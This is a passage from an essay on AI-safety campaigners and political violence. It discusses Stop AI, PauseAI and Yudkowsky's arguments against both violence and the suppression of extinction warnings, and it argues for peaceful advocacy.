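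Kaufmyn's case fits the claim better. After her conviction she said that Stop AI was shifting its focus from company executives to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". Other campaign groups already work mainly this way. ControlAI lobbies legislators and drafts laws, and PauseAI organises demonstrations for a halt to frontier development and forbids violence at them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had heard that both PauseAI and Stop AI had rejected Moreno-Gama's open interest in violence. This is hearsay, but if true, it suggests organised groups can discourage a potential attacker without being able to stop him.

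Yudkowsky accuses some enthusiasts for faster AI of encouraging violence themselves, by taunting people who fear extinction with the claim that they would attack developers if they were sincere. He infers that the taunters expect violence to help their own side, though they may only be trying to make their opponents look insincere. Either way, the taunt is a bad argument, because someone can sincerely believe that the world is in danger and see that an attack would not save it.

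He also rejects the demand that people stop warning about extinction in case a disturbed listener turns violent. The demand would be hard to apply fairly, because AI companies' own leaders have issued similar warnings. Kaufmyn explained her blockade partly by citing Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us". Suppressing the warnings could lead to far more deaths than any attacker would cause if they are correct, and would keep critics from hearing and refuting them if they are mistaken. American law also protects the warnings, since under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the government can punish advocacy of violence only when it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

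Campaigners have a right to warn that AI could cause human extinction, but not every way of doing so is wise. They can say that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, explain why and ask for a law without comparing engineers to gunmen or telling an audience where the engineers live.
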